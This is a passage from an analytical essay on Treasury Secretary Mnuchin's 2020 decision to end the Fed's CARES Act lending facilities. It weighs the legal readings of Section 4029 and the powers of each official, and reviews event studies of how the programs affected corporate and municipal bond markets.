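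Toomey objected that one can always imagine "some bad thing happening in the future". This is a good objection. A panic is always possible and could do enormous damage, so the same calculation could justify keeping any emergency program forever. The calculation also tends to leave out costs that build up slowly. For example, investors who expect the Fed to rescue them may lend too freely to weak companies, and politicians may press for easier terms. If *c* includes these costs, it grows with each renewal.

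The Fed had a partial answer to Toomey, because this emergency had a likely end. Powell said the country might see "the light at the end of the tunnel" by the middle of 2021, as vaccines became widely available. A six-month extension would have lasted until about then. But Powell gave no test for closing the programs. A specific condition, such as a certain number of months of normal borrowing costs, would have answered Toomey better.

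Crapo's objection concerned *D*, since the core ESF could still support new programs. Banking Dive put the fund at $74 billion. At ten dollars of lending per dollar of equity, that could support $740 billion in lending, or $540 billion if the $20 billion already pledged to other programs has to come out of the fund. Either amount is many times what the CARES Act facilities lent, but much less than the $1.95 trillion they had offered.

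The Fed might also have been able to calm investors before a new program was ready. By Powell's account, spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds fell substantially between 23 March and 6 April, though the Fed bought nothing through the corporate programs until 12 May. The relevant damage is therefore what occurs between the start of a panic and a credible announcement, which could be much less than the damage from having no program at all. A quick announcement would still have required the Fed and the Treasury to agree, and they had just disagreed in public.

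### A date chosen for a shorter pandemic

Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had taken part in the March negotiations, unexpectedly helped the case for an extension. He told the hearing that the negotiators had chosen the December date because they expected the virus to affect the economy for 90 days or six months, or until the end of the year "on the out side". If he was right, the date reflected a forecast that had turned out to be wrong. But Tillis thought it was up to Congress to pass another relief bill, and he did not conclude that Mnuchin should keep the programs open.

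By December the virus was spreading faster than ever. Brown said daily cases had quadrupled and daily deaths had more than doubled in the two months since Mnuchin and Powell last appeared. Powell said community bankers and others had told the Fed that many small businesses could fail over the winter. Brown also quoted the head of policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, who objected that closing the programs would remove "important liquidity options" when businesses most needed them.

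Much of this evidence concerned lost income, and even Powell accepted that loans could not replace it. He also said the economy had coped with new outbreaks better than the Fed had expected. The winter wave was a strong argument for relief spending but only a moderate one for emergency lending.

The case was somewhat stronger for states and cities. Hiteshew had warned in September that budget cuts and credit downgrades could disturb the municipal market again. The ratings firm Moody's downgraded New York State and New York City on 1 October. According to the House memo, the Republican comptroller of Suffolk County, New York, thought the county might need the municipal program in 2021. Closing it at the end of December would rule that out. Borrowers had to act even sooner, because the Federal Reserve Bank of New York required them to declare their interest at least 30 days beforehand.

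Borrowing increased as the deadline approached. Between 25 November and 30 December, the amount outstanding rose from $1.7 billion to $6.4 billion in the municipal program and from just under $6 billion to $16.5 billion in Main Street. Democrats could read this as evidence of growing need, but borrowers also had a reason to hurry once they knew the programs were closing. The totals do not show how many would have borrowed anyway.

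### Yellen's options

The Democrats' most serious charge, which Brown pressed at the hearing, was that Mnuchin was deliberately limiting what the next administration could do. The House memo cites a Bloomberg report of 24 November that Mnuchin planned to put the money out of Yellen's "easy reach" by moving it to the Treasury's general fund. She would then have had to ask Congress for more money, and nobody yet knew which party would control the Senate.

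This charge does not depend on whether the programs were needed. If Mnuchin had extended them for 90 days, Yellen could have kept them or let them lapse in March. By closing them and withdrawing the money, he made it much harder for her to keep them. When an official is about to leave and the evidence is unclear, there is a good case for choosing the option that his successor can more easily reverse. Mnuchin's main defence was that the law did not allow him to extend the programs. If so, he cannot be blamed for the closures, though he could still have left more of the money where it was.

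Some of the evidence about Mnuchin's motives is in his favour. Bond Case Briefs' *Treasury Opposes Extending Fed's Municipal Lending Program* (2020) reports that the Treasury already opposed extending the municipal program in October, before the election. Mnuchin also extended the other four programs to the end of March, which left Yellen to decide what to do with them. An official who only wanted to deny her emergency tools would probably have closed those as well.

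But the October position does not explain the request for the money. Datta and Amarnath, writing for the advocacy group Employ America, argued that the funds should stay in the ESF because the economy was so uncertain. They accepted that the Treasury could not make new investments after 31 December, but thought it could use the money to restructure its existing investments in the SPVs. Mnuchin's reading of the law would have allowed this use, but it was probably a small one, since he was already leaving enough equity to cover very large losses on the existing loans.

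The money was worth keeping mainly if Yellen could lawfully have used it to support new lending. Congress ruled that out in December. Powell later told Menendez in writing that in early January the Fed had returned about $62 billion the Treasury had paid into the programs and cancelled the Treasury's commitment to contribute more.

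## What the law ended, and who had the power to decide

Whether Yellen could have used the money depended on what Section 4029 had ended. Both sides agreed that the Treasury could make no new investments after 31 December 2020. Mnuchin thought the SPVs also had to stop lending on that date, while his critics thought the SPVs could keep using the money they already had.

According to a letter from four Democratic senators dated 5 November 2020 (Senate Banking Committee 2020), the Treasury had paid $37.5 billion into Main Street and $17.5 billion into the municipal program by late October, half of what it had pledged to each. At the programs' original ratios, these sums could support $300 billion of business loans and $250 billion of municipal debt. The two programs ended the year with a combined total of about $23 billion outstanding. If the critics were right, both could have kept lending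 for a long time without more money from the Treasury.

### Mnuchin's argument from intent

Mnuchin relied on his understanding of the drafters' intent. He believed that Congress wanted all new lending to stop, whether by the Treasury itself or by an SPV backed with Treasury equity. His phrase "directly or indirectly" does not appear in the clause. After the December hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked him in writing for his legal analysis. The Treasury's reply, printed by the Senate Banking Committee, cited Mnuchin's part in the negotiations and his belief about what Congress intended, and added that Congress had since taken the money back. Sinema received almost the same reply when she asked whether the Treasury had estimated the economic benefits of extending the programs.

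At the hearing, Mnuchin recalled sitting outside Schumer's office with Crapo and Schumer's staff after one in the morning, going through the final changes to the bill. Crapo agreed with him that the law required the programs to end. But Schumer and three other senators had told Mnuchin and Powell in the 5 November letter that the CARES Act was "clear" that the two agencies could extend the facilities together. People on both sides of the negotiation therefore thought the Act was clear but disagreed about what it meant. Their memories of the negotiations probably could not settle the disagreement, especially as most of the 96 senators who voted for the Act had not been in the room.

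The letter also casts some doubt on Mnuchin's claim that nobody had asked him about the December date. Two weeks before he acted, the four senators had asked him for guidance confirming that the facilities would make new loans after 31 December. He may have meant only the Oversight Commission's questions in October, which Menendez had just brought up.

Mnuchin's warning about lending the money out forever was a better argument. On his critics' reading, he said, "there would be no point of having the date". A Secretary could have put the unassigned $259 billion into a facility on 30 December, and on the critics' reading the facility could have lent against it in January. That would make the end date fairly weak, because an official could avoid it by acting a day early.

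But the date still ended the Treasury's direct loans to airlines and other companies, and it stopped any later Secretary from adding new money to the facilities. The Fed's regulation also limited how long the lending could last, because it ends every program within a year unless the Fed and the Treasury Secretary both agree to continue it.

### The argument from the text

The most detailed case against Mnuchin's reading came from Jay Sykes, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan advice. Sykes (2020) wrote *Section 4029 of the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act* in response to questions from the staff of a House subcommittee on the pandemic. In the memo, dated 17 December, ten days before the relief package became law, Sykes concluded that a court would probably find that the Secretary could extend the facilities despite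 Section 4029 and that, if he did, the Fed could keep lending through them.

Sykes began with the Supreme Court's often-repeated rule that when a statute's meaning is plain, a court applies it and looks no further. If the meaning of Section 4029 is plain, Mnuchin's memories of the negotiations are irrelevant, however accurate.

Sykes then asked whose authority Congress had ended when it terminated "the authority provided under this subtitle". The subtitle authorized "the Secretary", defined as the Treasury Secretary or his designee, to make loans and investments, including investments in Fed programs. It restricted the kinds of program he could invest in but gave the Fed no powers. The Fed's authority to lend came from Section 13(3), part of a different and much older law, so that authority did not expire when the Secretary's did.

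A defender of Mnuchin might reply that every SPV loan used the Treasury's authority indirectly, because Treasury money would take the first losses. Sykes answered that the Treasury played no part in these loans. It had bought a stake in the SPV, and a Federal Reserve Bank then decided what the SPV would buy. Suppose a woman buys shares in a bank in November, and the bank issues a mortgage in January. She may lose money if the borrower defaults, but she did not make a new investment in January.

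This is a more convincing reading of the words than Mnuchin's. It explains why Congress wrote "authority provided under this subtitle", whereas Mnuchin has to add the idea of indirect lending. He could still reasonably complain that Congress had written a weak end date, but a court would not normally strengthen a weak clause by adding words.

Peter Conti-Brown, a legal scholar who studies the Fed, had already made the same basic argument for Brookings in November, concluding that Mnuchin was "solely responsible" for withdrawing the money. Sykes cites him, so the two opinions are not fully independent. Conti-Brown also argued that Mnuchin had accepted that the facilities would stay open, since he was leaving some Treasury money in them. This does not follow, because the SPVs held loans that would last for years and needed equity to cover losses on those loans even if they made no new ones.

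The Congressional Research Service updated another report, *Pandemic-Related Statutory Provisions Expiring in 2020* (2020), on the day Sykes finished his memo. According to a footnote in it, after 31 December the remaining funds could support only existing assistance, and "the authority to make new loans expires". The footnote concerns money that Congress had given to the Treasury, so it probably refers to the Treasury's authority and is consistent with the memo, though on a quick reading it sounds like Mnuchin's view.

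### "Remaining funds"

Another provision, Section 4027(c)(1), gave Mnuchin's side a more promising textual argument. From 1 January 2021, the Treasury could use "any remaining funds made available under section 4003(b)" only to restructure existing loans and investments, exercise options and other rights from earlier investments, and pay costs. New lending was not on the list, so if the Treasury equity inside an SPV counted as "remaining funds", the SPV could not use it to support a new loan, even if the Fed still had authority to lend.

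Crapo and other Republican senators wrote to Mnuchin and Powell on 25 November, and Sykes cites their letter as the opposing view on this provision. Toomey said that every Republican on the Banking Committee had signed a letter, probably this one.

Sykes replied by comparing the wording of the two sections. In Section 4003(b), Congress called money "available" when the Secretary could still spend it and "used" once he had lent or invested it. For example, any amounts available for direct loans but "not used" for them became available for investment in the Fed's programs. Courts usually assume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute. If that holds here, the "remaining funds made available" were the funds the Secretary had not yet used, which excluded money he had already invested in an SPV.

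The list of permitted purposes also supports Sykes, although he did not make this point. Congress allowed the Treasury to spend remaining funds on restructuring its existing investments, which makes most sense if the funds and the investments are separate.

The law was less clear about money that the Treasury had pledged but not yet paid. Sykes estimated that by 9 December the Treasury had transferred $114 billion of the $195 billion it had committed, leaving $81 billion unpaid. A payment in January could count as a new investment or as the completion of an old one. Sykes's conclusion covers only money invested before the deadline, while Conti-Brown thought the law prohibited new "commitments", which might leave old ones in force. This uncertainty probably would not have mattered much, because the SPVs already had far more equity than their lending required.

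### Bill S. 4775

Sykes found some further support in S. 4775, a bill that McConnell had introduced in September 2020. One section would have amended Section 4029 to stop the CARES Act facilities from making new loans or purchases after 4 January 2021. This amendment would have been unnecessary if Section 4029 already stopped them on 31 December.

The inference is reasonable but fairly weak, because legislators sometimes restate a rule when they worry that someone will misread it. In *Toomey statement on emergency lending facility provision*, Toomey said that the Republicans' December proposal largely mirrored language that had been public since September, and that it ensured the facilities would expire "as the CARES Act intended". According to the Congressional Record (2020), he told the Senate on 21 December that the new law would "definitively" end them, but he could have wanted to remove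 other people's doubts even if he had none.

Democrats had also asked for clarification of something they said was already clear. The four senators wanted guidance from the Fed and the Treasury to remove "undue uncertainty" about lending after December. In a letter that month, Senator Van Hollen's office similarly asked the agencies to clarify their authority to make new loans. If a request for clarification counts against a reading of the law, it counts against both readings here. S. 4775 is a good reason to doubt that Section 4029 was "very clear", as Mnuchin claimed, but Sykes's argument from the text does not depend on the bill.

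The December law is also consistent with either reading. The current version of Section 4029, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, deals with the Treasury's authority in one subsection and the Fed's programs in another. Congress would have written it this way if the original clause had not covered the Fed, but also if it wanted to end the argument over whether the clause did.

### Who held which power

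Keeping a facility open required several different powers, and no single official held them all.

| Power | Who held it | Source of the power | After 31 December 2020, on Sykes's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest new CARES Act money in an SPV | Treasury Secretary | CARES Act, Section 4003 | Ended |
| Extend a facility | The Fed and the Treasury Secretary, who both had to agree | Section 13(3), the Fed's regulation and the term sheets | Continued |
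| Manage an SPV and choose its loans | A Federal Reserve Bank | The agreement that governed the SPV | Continued, if the facility was extended |
| Get back money already invested | Disputed | Mnuchin cited Section 4029 | Section 4029 did not require it |

The SPVs were Delaware limited liability companies. According to Sykes, their agreements gave the Federal Reserve Banks the exclusive right to manage them. The Treasury could not "take part in the management or control of the business" or act on an SPV's behalf. Its only voting or consent right was a limited one to review and approve changes to the agreements. The Treasury's investment therefore did not give Mnuchin the power to order an SPV to stop buying bonds.

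Mnuchin could refuse an extension because he was Treasury Secretary, regardless of how much the Treasury had invested. Powell confirmed in a written answer to Cortez Masto that the Treasury must approve every emergency lending facility, including those that receive no Treasury money, such as two of the four that Mnuchin extended.

Mnuchin did not need his reading of Section 4029 to close the facilities, because they would have closed on the same day if he had withheld his consent.

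His legal reading changed who was responsible for the closure. If the law ended the programs, he had no choice and did not have to defend the decision on economic grounds. If Sykes was right that he could have extended them, senators could fairly expect him to explain why the economy no longer needed them. The reading also mattered for his successor, who could reconsider a refusal to extend the programs but could not use a power that had expired.

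Mnuchin's veto covered only lending under Section 13(3). Conti-Brown pointed out that, without involving the Treasury, the Fed could buy some assets under Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act and lend to banks through its discount window. It could have offered banks cheaper funding if they lent more to their customers, as the Bank of England had done. Conti-Brown thought these options faced technical or political obstacles but no legal ones. They were only a partial substitute for the facilities, because it would have been easier to help banks' customers this way than to help a city that wanted to sell short-term debt.

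### Could the Fed have kept the money?

Datta and Amarnath argued that the Fed had no legal obligation to return anything. The SPV agreements give this some support, since an investor without control rights usually cannot withdraw its money at will. In the Treasury's announcement, Mnuchin said he was "requesting" the money. He based the request on his reading of Section 4029 and did not mention any right under the agreements.

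But a refusal would have had a limited effect, because most of the $429 billion had never left the Treasury. The Fed did hold the roughly $62 billion that it returned in January. Keeping that money would, in practice, have preserved it for Yellen, because the Fed could not have used it for new loans after 31 December without the Secretary's agreement.

Datta and Amarnath also suggested that Powell take the milder course of returning the money on condition that it go back to the ESF. They argued that the law required the money to stay in the ESF until 2026. Congress had appropriated the $500 billion to the ESF to carry out the purposes of the subtitle, which did not include reducing the national debt. They also cited the provision that sends leftover funds to the general fund in 2026. If the Treasury could move the money to the general fund at any time, it is hard to see why Congress chose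 a date five years away.

This is a good argument about the $259 billion that the Treasury had never assigned. Mnuchin replied at the hearing that Section 4003 determined where the "proceeds" went, but money the Treasury had never spent is not obviously "proceeds." His reply works better for equity returned from an SPV. Datta and Amarnath accepted that no provision expressly prohibited an earlier transfer, so they inferred a prohibition from the date and the permitted uses.

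They also went too far in thinking that the Fed could continue to "inject capital" into its SPVs using money already in the ESF, because Section 4029 limited only the Treasury. The ESF belongs to the Treasury, and although the Fed could lend its own money to an SPV, it had no power to invest the Treasury's.

Powell complied because he accepted the Secretary's authority over the money. His letter of 20 November avoided endorsing Mnuchin's legal argument, which Datta and Amarnath noted with approval. On 1 December, however, he told Sinema that the Secretary's voice was "the authoritative one" and that "we accept that reading of the law".

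Powell conceded more than he needed to. The CARES Act gave the Secretary authority over the Treasury's investments, but it did not let him decide what the Fed could do under Section 13(3). Powell could have said that the Fed disagreed with Mnuchin's reading of the law but would close the facilities anyway, because it could not extend them without his consent. That would have made it clearer that Mnuchin was making a choice, and would have left Yellen in a slightly better position to make a different one.

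Powell may have had other, unstated reasons. The Fed needed Mnuchin's signature to extend the other four programs, and it would have to work with the Treasury whoever ran it. Keeping public money that the Treasury wanted back would also have given Toomey a much better example of the Fed taking over decisions that belonged to elected politicians.

The Fed complied, but it did not return the money until January, after Congress had rescinded the unused funds. It therefore never had to decide whether to return the money based on Mnuchin's reading of the law alone.

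### Why no court was likely to rule

Sykes's memo predicted how a court would interpret Section 4029, but he did not expect a court to rule on the question. The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only real disputes in which the person suing has suffered a "concrete and particularized" injury. Sykes thought it unlikely that anyone could meet this requirement, so a judge would probably dismiss any lawsuit.

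Suffolk County's comptroller, for example, thought the county might need the municipal program in 2021. To sue, the county would have had to show a real loss, and a possible future need for a loan is probably not enough. It would also have had to show that winning would help. Even if a judge agreed that Section 4029 allowed an extension, Mnuchin could still have refused to grant one, leaving the county no better off. A company hoping for a Main Street loan would have had the same difficulty.

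The Fed was in the best position to contest Mnuchin's reading, but had accepted it. The six weeks between his letter and the closing date also left little time to challenge it.

If a Secretary had taken the opposite view and extended the facilities, opponents would have found it almost as hard to sue. A taxpayer or senator who thought the lending was illegal would have struggled to show a personal injury. A private lender that lost business to a facility might have had a better case, but the Fed had set its terms so that borrowers would go to private lenders first.

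In practice, the Treasury Secretary, whose consent the Fed needed to extend the programs, also decided what the clause meant. He could refuse an extension and say that the law required him to refuse, with no independent check on whether that was true. Sykes's memo was careful and probably right, but it was only advice. Congress could overrule the Secretary by passing a new law, but that would have been difficult for a divided Congress, and in December it closed the programs instead.

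### Could Yellen have reversed the decision?

With no judge to decide what the law meant, Yellen could also have adopted Sykes's reading once the Senate confirmed her, as easily as Mnuchin had adopted his own. Powell had deferred to Mnuchin's interpretation as Secretary, so it would have been awkward for him not to defer to Yellen's.

If Congress had passed no new law in December, the facilities would have been closed for at least three weeks by the time Yellen took office. She and the Fed might have had to treat them as new programs, which would have required another vote by the Fed's governors and her prior approval. As Sykes reads it, Section 4029 would not have blocked either step. Funding the programs would have been harder, and how to do it depended on where the money was by then.

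Yellen would have had the strongest case for using whatever equity was still in the SPVs, because the Treasury had invested it before the deadline and would not have needed to invest more. Mnuchin's own request would have left about $25 billion there. At the original average of ten dollars of lending per dollar of equity, that could support $250 billion in total, or about $209 billion on top of the $41.1 billion outstanding at the end of December. This estimate is rough, since the equity was divided among separate SPVs and the Fed would have had to accept the same level of risk again. But the additional $209 billion is about five times what the facilities had lent, and Yellen would not have needed any of the money Mnuchin wanted back to support it.

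Money that had gone back to the ESF would have been harder to use. To return it to an SPV, the Treasury would have had to make a payment after 31 December, which looks very much like the new investment that everyone agreed the law prohibited. Even Conti-Brown, who thought Yellen had a strong case for cancelling Mnuchin's withdrawal, acknowledged that the restored funding might count as a prohibited "new loan".

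Datta and Amarnath also argued that the Treasury's power to restructure its existing investments let it add equity to them. They pointed out that Congress could have left "other investments" out of the restructuring provision if it had not wanted the provision to cover the SPVs. Congress later did almost exactly that, and Section 4029 now allows changes only to the Treasury's direct loans and guarantees. Their reading was at least possible under the original wording. But if the Treasury could add unlimited new equity and call it restructuring, the end date would have meant very little, and Mnuchin's complaint about a loophole would have been justified.

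If Mnuchin had moved the money to the general fund, Yellen could have argued that the transfer was unlawful, but she would have had to persuade the rest of the government to undo it.

So Yellen could probably have reopened the facilities on a smaller scale, and might have been able to restore their full backing if she took a legal risk. Conti-Brown warned that the political risk was also serious, because many Republicans would have objected. Yellen would have been asking the Fed to join her in using a disputed power in her first weeks in office, when credit markets were calm.

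Republicans did not want to rely on Yellen's caution. Haggerty reported in *Republicans push to terminate CARES Act facilities for good* that Toomey wanted the relief package to end the facilities "explicitly and permanently". This does not prove that Republicans doubted Mnuchin's reading of Section 4029, because they also wanted to stop Yellen from setting up similar programs with other money, which no one read the section as preventing. Cortez Masto asked Powell in writing how the Fed would proceed if the next Secretary restored the funds to the ESF. Congress had changed the law by the time he replied, and he answered that the Fed could make no new purchases through the facilities.

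## What the closure did to credit markets

By the time Yellen took office, the programs had closed and the markets they had supported were calm. Bond investors seem to have lost very little in the first months after the closure, so someone who agreed with Mnuchin could fairly ask what harm it had done. But researchers have studied the opening of the programs much more closely than their end, and some of their findings about the opening make the later calm harder to interpret.

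Most of their results are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A company that pays 50 basis points more on $1 billion of debt pays an extra $5 million a year.

### How the first announcement affected corporate bonds

The Fed announced the two corporate bond programs on 23 March 2020. Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar (2020), in *It's What You Say and What You Buy*, measured the effect with an event study, which compares prices just before and after a piece of news so that other events have less time to affect them. All three worked at the New York Fed, which ran the programs.

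Testing whether the Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility itself helped also required a comparison group. The facility could buy individual bonds only if they had up to five years left to run and came from companies with investment-grade ratings, which mark a borrower as unlikely to default. If the facility helped, these bonds should have gained more than those that did not qualify.

Over three days, spreads on just over 1,000 bonds fell by more than 90 basis points on average. Spreads on eligible bonds rated A or better fell by about 52 basis points more than that, and those on eligible bonds rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade category, by about 74 more. When Boyarchenko and colleagues compared eligible and ineligible bonds from the same company, the gap was still 45 to 53 basis points. This comparison is more convincing because good news about a company's sales should help all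 of its bonds.

The spread on a bond partly reflects the chance that the company will default and partly the extra return that investors want for bearing that risk. Most of the improvement came from a fall in that extra return. Investors saw default as only slightly less likely than before, but they had become much more willing to hold risky debt, as one would expect if the Fed had calmed a panic.

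Companies could also sell new bonds again. An investment-grade company with debt due within two years had a 0.74% chance of issuing a bond in a given week before the pandemic, and a 2.21% chance between the announcement and the end of June. For companies below investment grade with debt coming due, the chance fell from 0.39% to almost zero in the first month of the pandemic, then rose to 0.88% after the announcement. The Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility, which would have bought new bonds, was not yet open.

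Many of the companies that borrowed did not urgently need the money. Among investment-grade companies with no debt due within two years, the weekly chance of issuing a bond rose from 0.42% to 1.36%. Boyarchenko and colleagues warn that a company can use a new bond to repay older debt or build up cash, so more borrowing does not necessarily mean more investment. Bond market data are therefore only indirect evidence about the wider economy.

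### Did it matter which bonds the Fed could buy?

The Fed also took other measures on 23 March, including expanding its purchases of mortgage-backed securities and reviving TALF. The comparison of eligible and ineligible bonds was supposed to separate the effects of the corporate programs from those of the other measures, but it has a serious problem.

Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues found the problem in their own results in *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk*. The latest version, from March 2024, compares eligible and ineligible bonds from the same investment-grade companies. Spreads on eligible bonds fell by 48 basis points more than spreads on ineligible bonds within two days of the announcement, and by 77 more within ten days. This seems at first to agree with the New York Fed study.

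But the eligible bonds were also the ones closest to maturity. Investors normally demand a larger spread on a longer bond. In mid-March 2020 this pattern reversed, because investors who urgently needed cash sold their short-term, high-quality bonds first, and those spreads rose the most. Short-term bonds therefore had further to recover, and might have recovered faster even if the Fed had set no maturity limit.

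Gilchrist and colleagues allowed for this by letting the effect vary with the time left on each bond. For an eligible bond with *t* years left, they estimate that the extra fall in its spread within two days was

0.70 − 0.13 × *t* percentage points.

The extra fall in spreads was 57 basis points for bonds with one year left to maturity, but only 5 for bonds with five years left, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If eligibility explained the extra fall, the size of the fall should change sharply at the five-year limit. Instead, the estimates imply that the spread fell by about 39 basis points in total on a bond just inside the limit and by about 34 on one just outside it.

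The Fed's announcement seems to have calmed the whole investment-grade market, including the bonds the program could not buy. The promise to buy some bonds may have reassured investors about all of them, in which case the program was more powerful than the simple comparison suggests. Or investors may have responded to everything the Fed did that day, in which case the program explains only part of the effect. Gilchrist and colleagues emphasise the Fed's general commitment to support the economy, but their method cannot show how well that commitment would have worked if it had not included a bond-buying program.

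There is better evidence that eligibility mattered for weaker borrowers. On 9 April the Fed extended the programs to companies that had lost their investment-grade rating after 22 March. Boyarchenko and colleagues estimate that, over three days, spreads on these companies' newly eligible bonds fell roughly 140 basis points more than spreads on ineligible bonds, or about 34 more when comparing bonds from the same company. The Fed also announced the Municipal Liquidity Facility and a program for small-business lenders that day, although the paper says it made no other announcements. Neither program would have given special help to a large company that had just lost its investment-grade rating, so the result is still some evidence that eligibility mattered.

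### The effect of the purchases

Different versions of the Gilchrist study give different impressions of whether the Fed needed to buy anything. Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues (2021) reported that a bond's spread narrowed by about 5 basis points when the Fed bought it, and called the effect of the purchases "negligible". In the 2024 version, spreads on the bonds the Fed bought at first narrowed by 11 basis points more than those on ineligible bonds. Part of this difference disappeared within an hour, but 3 basis points remained six to eight hours later. The effect came entirely from lower-rated investment-grade bonds.

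The newer estimate of 3 basis points is similar to the earlier one, but Gilchrist and colleagues now describe it more favourably, as "sizable" given how little the Fed bought. The newer estimate deserves more weight because it compares the purchased bonds with others and follows them for several hours. In both versions, they attribute most of the program's effect to the announcements.

In the New York Fed study, Boyarchenko and colleagues report that spreads fell by about 6 basis points around each purchase. Spreads were falling anyway in the summer of 2020, and after accounting for the date, the estimated effect of buying a bond directly is about 2 to 3 basis points. The study finds no clear effect from buying funds that held bonds.

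The Fed was buying very few bonds by late November, so ending the purchases can hardly have mattered. If the closure harmed the corporate bond market, it did so by removing the promise to buy more in a crisis.

### Cities and counties near the population limit

The Municipal Liquidity Facility's population minimums, which the Fed lowered to 500,000 for counties and 250,000 for cities on 27 April, were easier to study. *The Option Value of Municipal Liquidity* (Haughwout, Hyman and Shachar, 2021) uses a regression discontinuity design to compare places just above these minimums with places just below them. A county of 505,000 people is probably much like a county of 495,000, but only the larger one could borrow from the Fed.

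For most places, access made no detectable difference to the yield on their bonds, which is the return an investor earns at the current price. But among places rated A or BBB, yields were about 75 basis points, or roughly a quarter, lower just above the cutoff than just below it, where they averaged about 308 basis points.

The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 34 basis points and a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 142. Only 43 low-rated cities and counties had populations within 100,000 of the eligibility cutoff. The eligible ones also had yields about 25 basis points lower than the ineligible ones before the crisis, although that gap could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the program's effect was closer to 50 basis points.

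The Fed's program is a more likely explanation for this pattern than the grants Congress had also given to cities and counties with more than 500,000 people. The grants came a month earlier, but yields on bonds from low-rated cities and counties diverged only when the Fed announced its new population limits.

None of these places borrowed from the Fed, so this is good evidence that an offer to lend can help a borrower who never uses it. Four of the 23 low-rated places just above the cutoff sold new bonds to private investors after the announcement, compared with one of the 20 just below. These numbers are too small to show much by themselves, but they are consistent with that conclusion.

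The study gives weaker evidence that the program saved public jobs. In May and June 2020, counties above the cutoff kept roughly 420 to 520 more service workers than similar counties below it, where the average loss was about 1,700. But the difference began to appear before the Fed announced the new limits. Haughwout and colleagues think the grants were mostly responsible, which fits Mnuchin's preference for grants over loans.

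Other estimates of the municipal program's effect are much larger. In a later review of the evidence, Haughwout, Hyman and Shachar (2022) cite Bordo and Duca's estimate that the program reduced the rise in municipal spreads by 5 to 8 percentage points (500 to 800 basis points). Bordo and Duca studied how spreads changed over time, but the Fed, Congress and the Treasury each took several actions that spring, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to one program. The population study's estimate is smaller but more trustworthy, though it measures only the advantage of being eligible and would miss any benefit to the whole market.

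### Who borrowed before the deadline

According to a review by Haughwout and colleagues, the municipal program made only four loans, to two borrowers: the state of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA).

| Date of loan | Borrower | Amount | Term | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2020 | Illinois | $1.2 billion | 1 year | 3.36% |
| 26 August 2020 | MTA | $0.45 billion | 3 years | 1.93% |
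| 17 December 2020 | Illinois | $2.0 billion | 3 years | 3.42% |
| 17 December 2020 | MTA | $2.91 billion | 3 years | 1.33% |

The program lent about three-quarters of the money on a single day, four weeks after Mnuchin's letter. Both borrowers evidently still found the Fed's terms attractive in December, when most governments could borrow more cheaply elsewhere. New Jersey, for example, had considered selling $4 billion of debt to the program, but its adviser found that private investors offered a better price.

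The December loans suggest that the closure hurt weaker borrowers somewhat, though probably not the MTA or Illinois very much. The MTA had already borrowed the maximum, so extending the program on the same terms would not have helped it. Illinois had used only about a third of its limit and could have borrowed roughly $6.4 billion more. It had also begun to repay its first loan early, in November, which suggests it was not about to run out of cash.

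The program's $500 billion limit is a poor standard for judging its use. State and local governments had issued less than $100 billion of short-term notes in all of 2019. Hiteshew, the Fed official who helped create the program, later explained that the limit was meant to show investors how committed the Fed and the Treasury were, not to forecast how much governments would borrow.

Main Street is where the closure is most likely to have done direct harm. The program's outstanding loans nearly tripled in the last five weeks of the year, and firms that applied too late lost the chance of a loan. Some of these firms would have failed anyway, and others would have found credit elsewhere. Most Main Street borrowers had no bonds for investors to trade, so studies of bond spreads reveal almost nothing about this harm, and calm bond markets in January are not evidence against it.

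### The reaction to Mnuchin's letter

Boyarchenko and colleagues studied the closure with the same method they had used for the opening, looking at the days around Mnuchin's letter and around the end of the year. The table shows how much more spreads changed on eligible bonds than on ineligible ones. It converts their average daily changes into three-day totals.

| News | Compared with all ineligible bonds | Compared with the same company's ineligible bonds |
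|---|---|---|
| Programs announced, 23 March | 52 to 74 basis points lower | 45 to 53 basis points lower |
| Mnuchin's letter, 19 November | 5 basis points higher | 2 basis points higher |
| Purchases end, 31 December | No clear change | No clear change |

The letter reversed at most about a tenth of the advantage that eligible bonds had gained in March. On $1 billion of debt, 5 basis points is $500,000 a year. Companies with debt due within two years, which another freeze would have hurt most, did no worse than others. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, a common measure of how easy a bond is to trade, did not clearly change either.

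Boyarchenko and colleagues think these results are consistent with the programs no longer being an important backstop by the end of 2020. That supports Mnuchin and Toomey's position.

Another of their results is slightly less reassuring. Spreads on eligible bonds had recovered more since the worst week of March than spreads on ineligible ones, and that lead lasted until the programs closed at the end of the year, then disappeared. This could mean investors valued the programs to the end. But the eligible bonds were short-term, and short-term bonds had fallen furthest in March, so their lead might have faded as the market returned to normal, and the timing could be a coincidence.

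A larger problem with using this method to study the closure is that it can detect harm only if eligible bonds suffered more than ineligible ones. If Gilchrist and colleagues are right, the March announcement helped both groups, with little difference at the five-year limit. Withdrawing the promise might then have hurt both about equally, and comparing them would not reveal the harm.

Corporate spreads fell across the market in the three days after Mnuchin's letter, so there was no visible panic. But those days also brought good news. On 23 November AstraZeneca reported that its COVID-19 vaccine worked, and the press reported that Biden had chosen Yellen as Treasury secretary. Spreads might have fallen further without the letter, but there is no reliable way to tell.

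Haughwout and colleagues' review of the municipal program reports that state and local governments sold a record $484 billion of bonds in 2020, 14% more than the year before, and that conditions remained favourable to borrowers into 2021. It does not include a similar test of the letter's effect, but these figures make it unlikely that the closure seriously damaged the municipal market as a whole. They are less informative about low-rated cities and counties, which had gained the most from access to the program and account for a small share of total sales.

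### Why calm markets do not settle the dispute

The Fed wanted to keep the programs in case of another panic, and no panic came. The closure looks better in hindsight for that reason, but the outcome doesn't show whether the risk was reasonable in November, or what would have happened if there had been a panic that winter.

The small reaction to the letter is better evidence, because investors had to judge the risk at the time. But we would expect a small reaction even if the programs offered valuable protection against an unlikely event. Suppose investors see a 4% chance of another panic, in which spreads on eligible bonds would be 200 basis points higher without the programs. The protection is then worth 8 basis points on average. Suppose also that the letter reduces the chance that the programs will be available from 70% to 30%. Spreads should then rise by 40% of 8 basis points, or about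 3.

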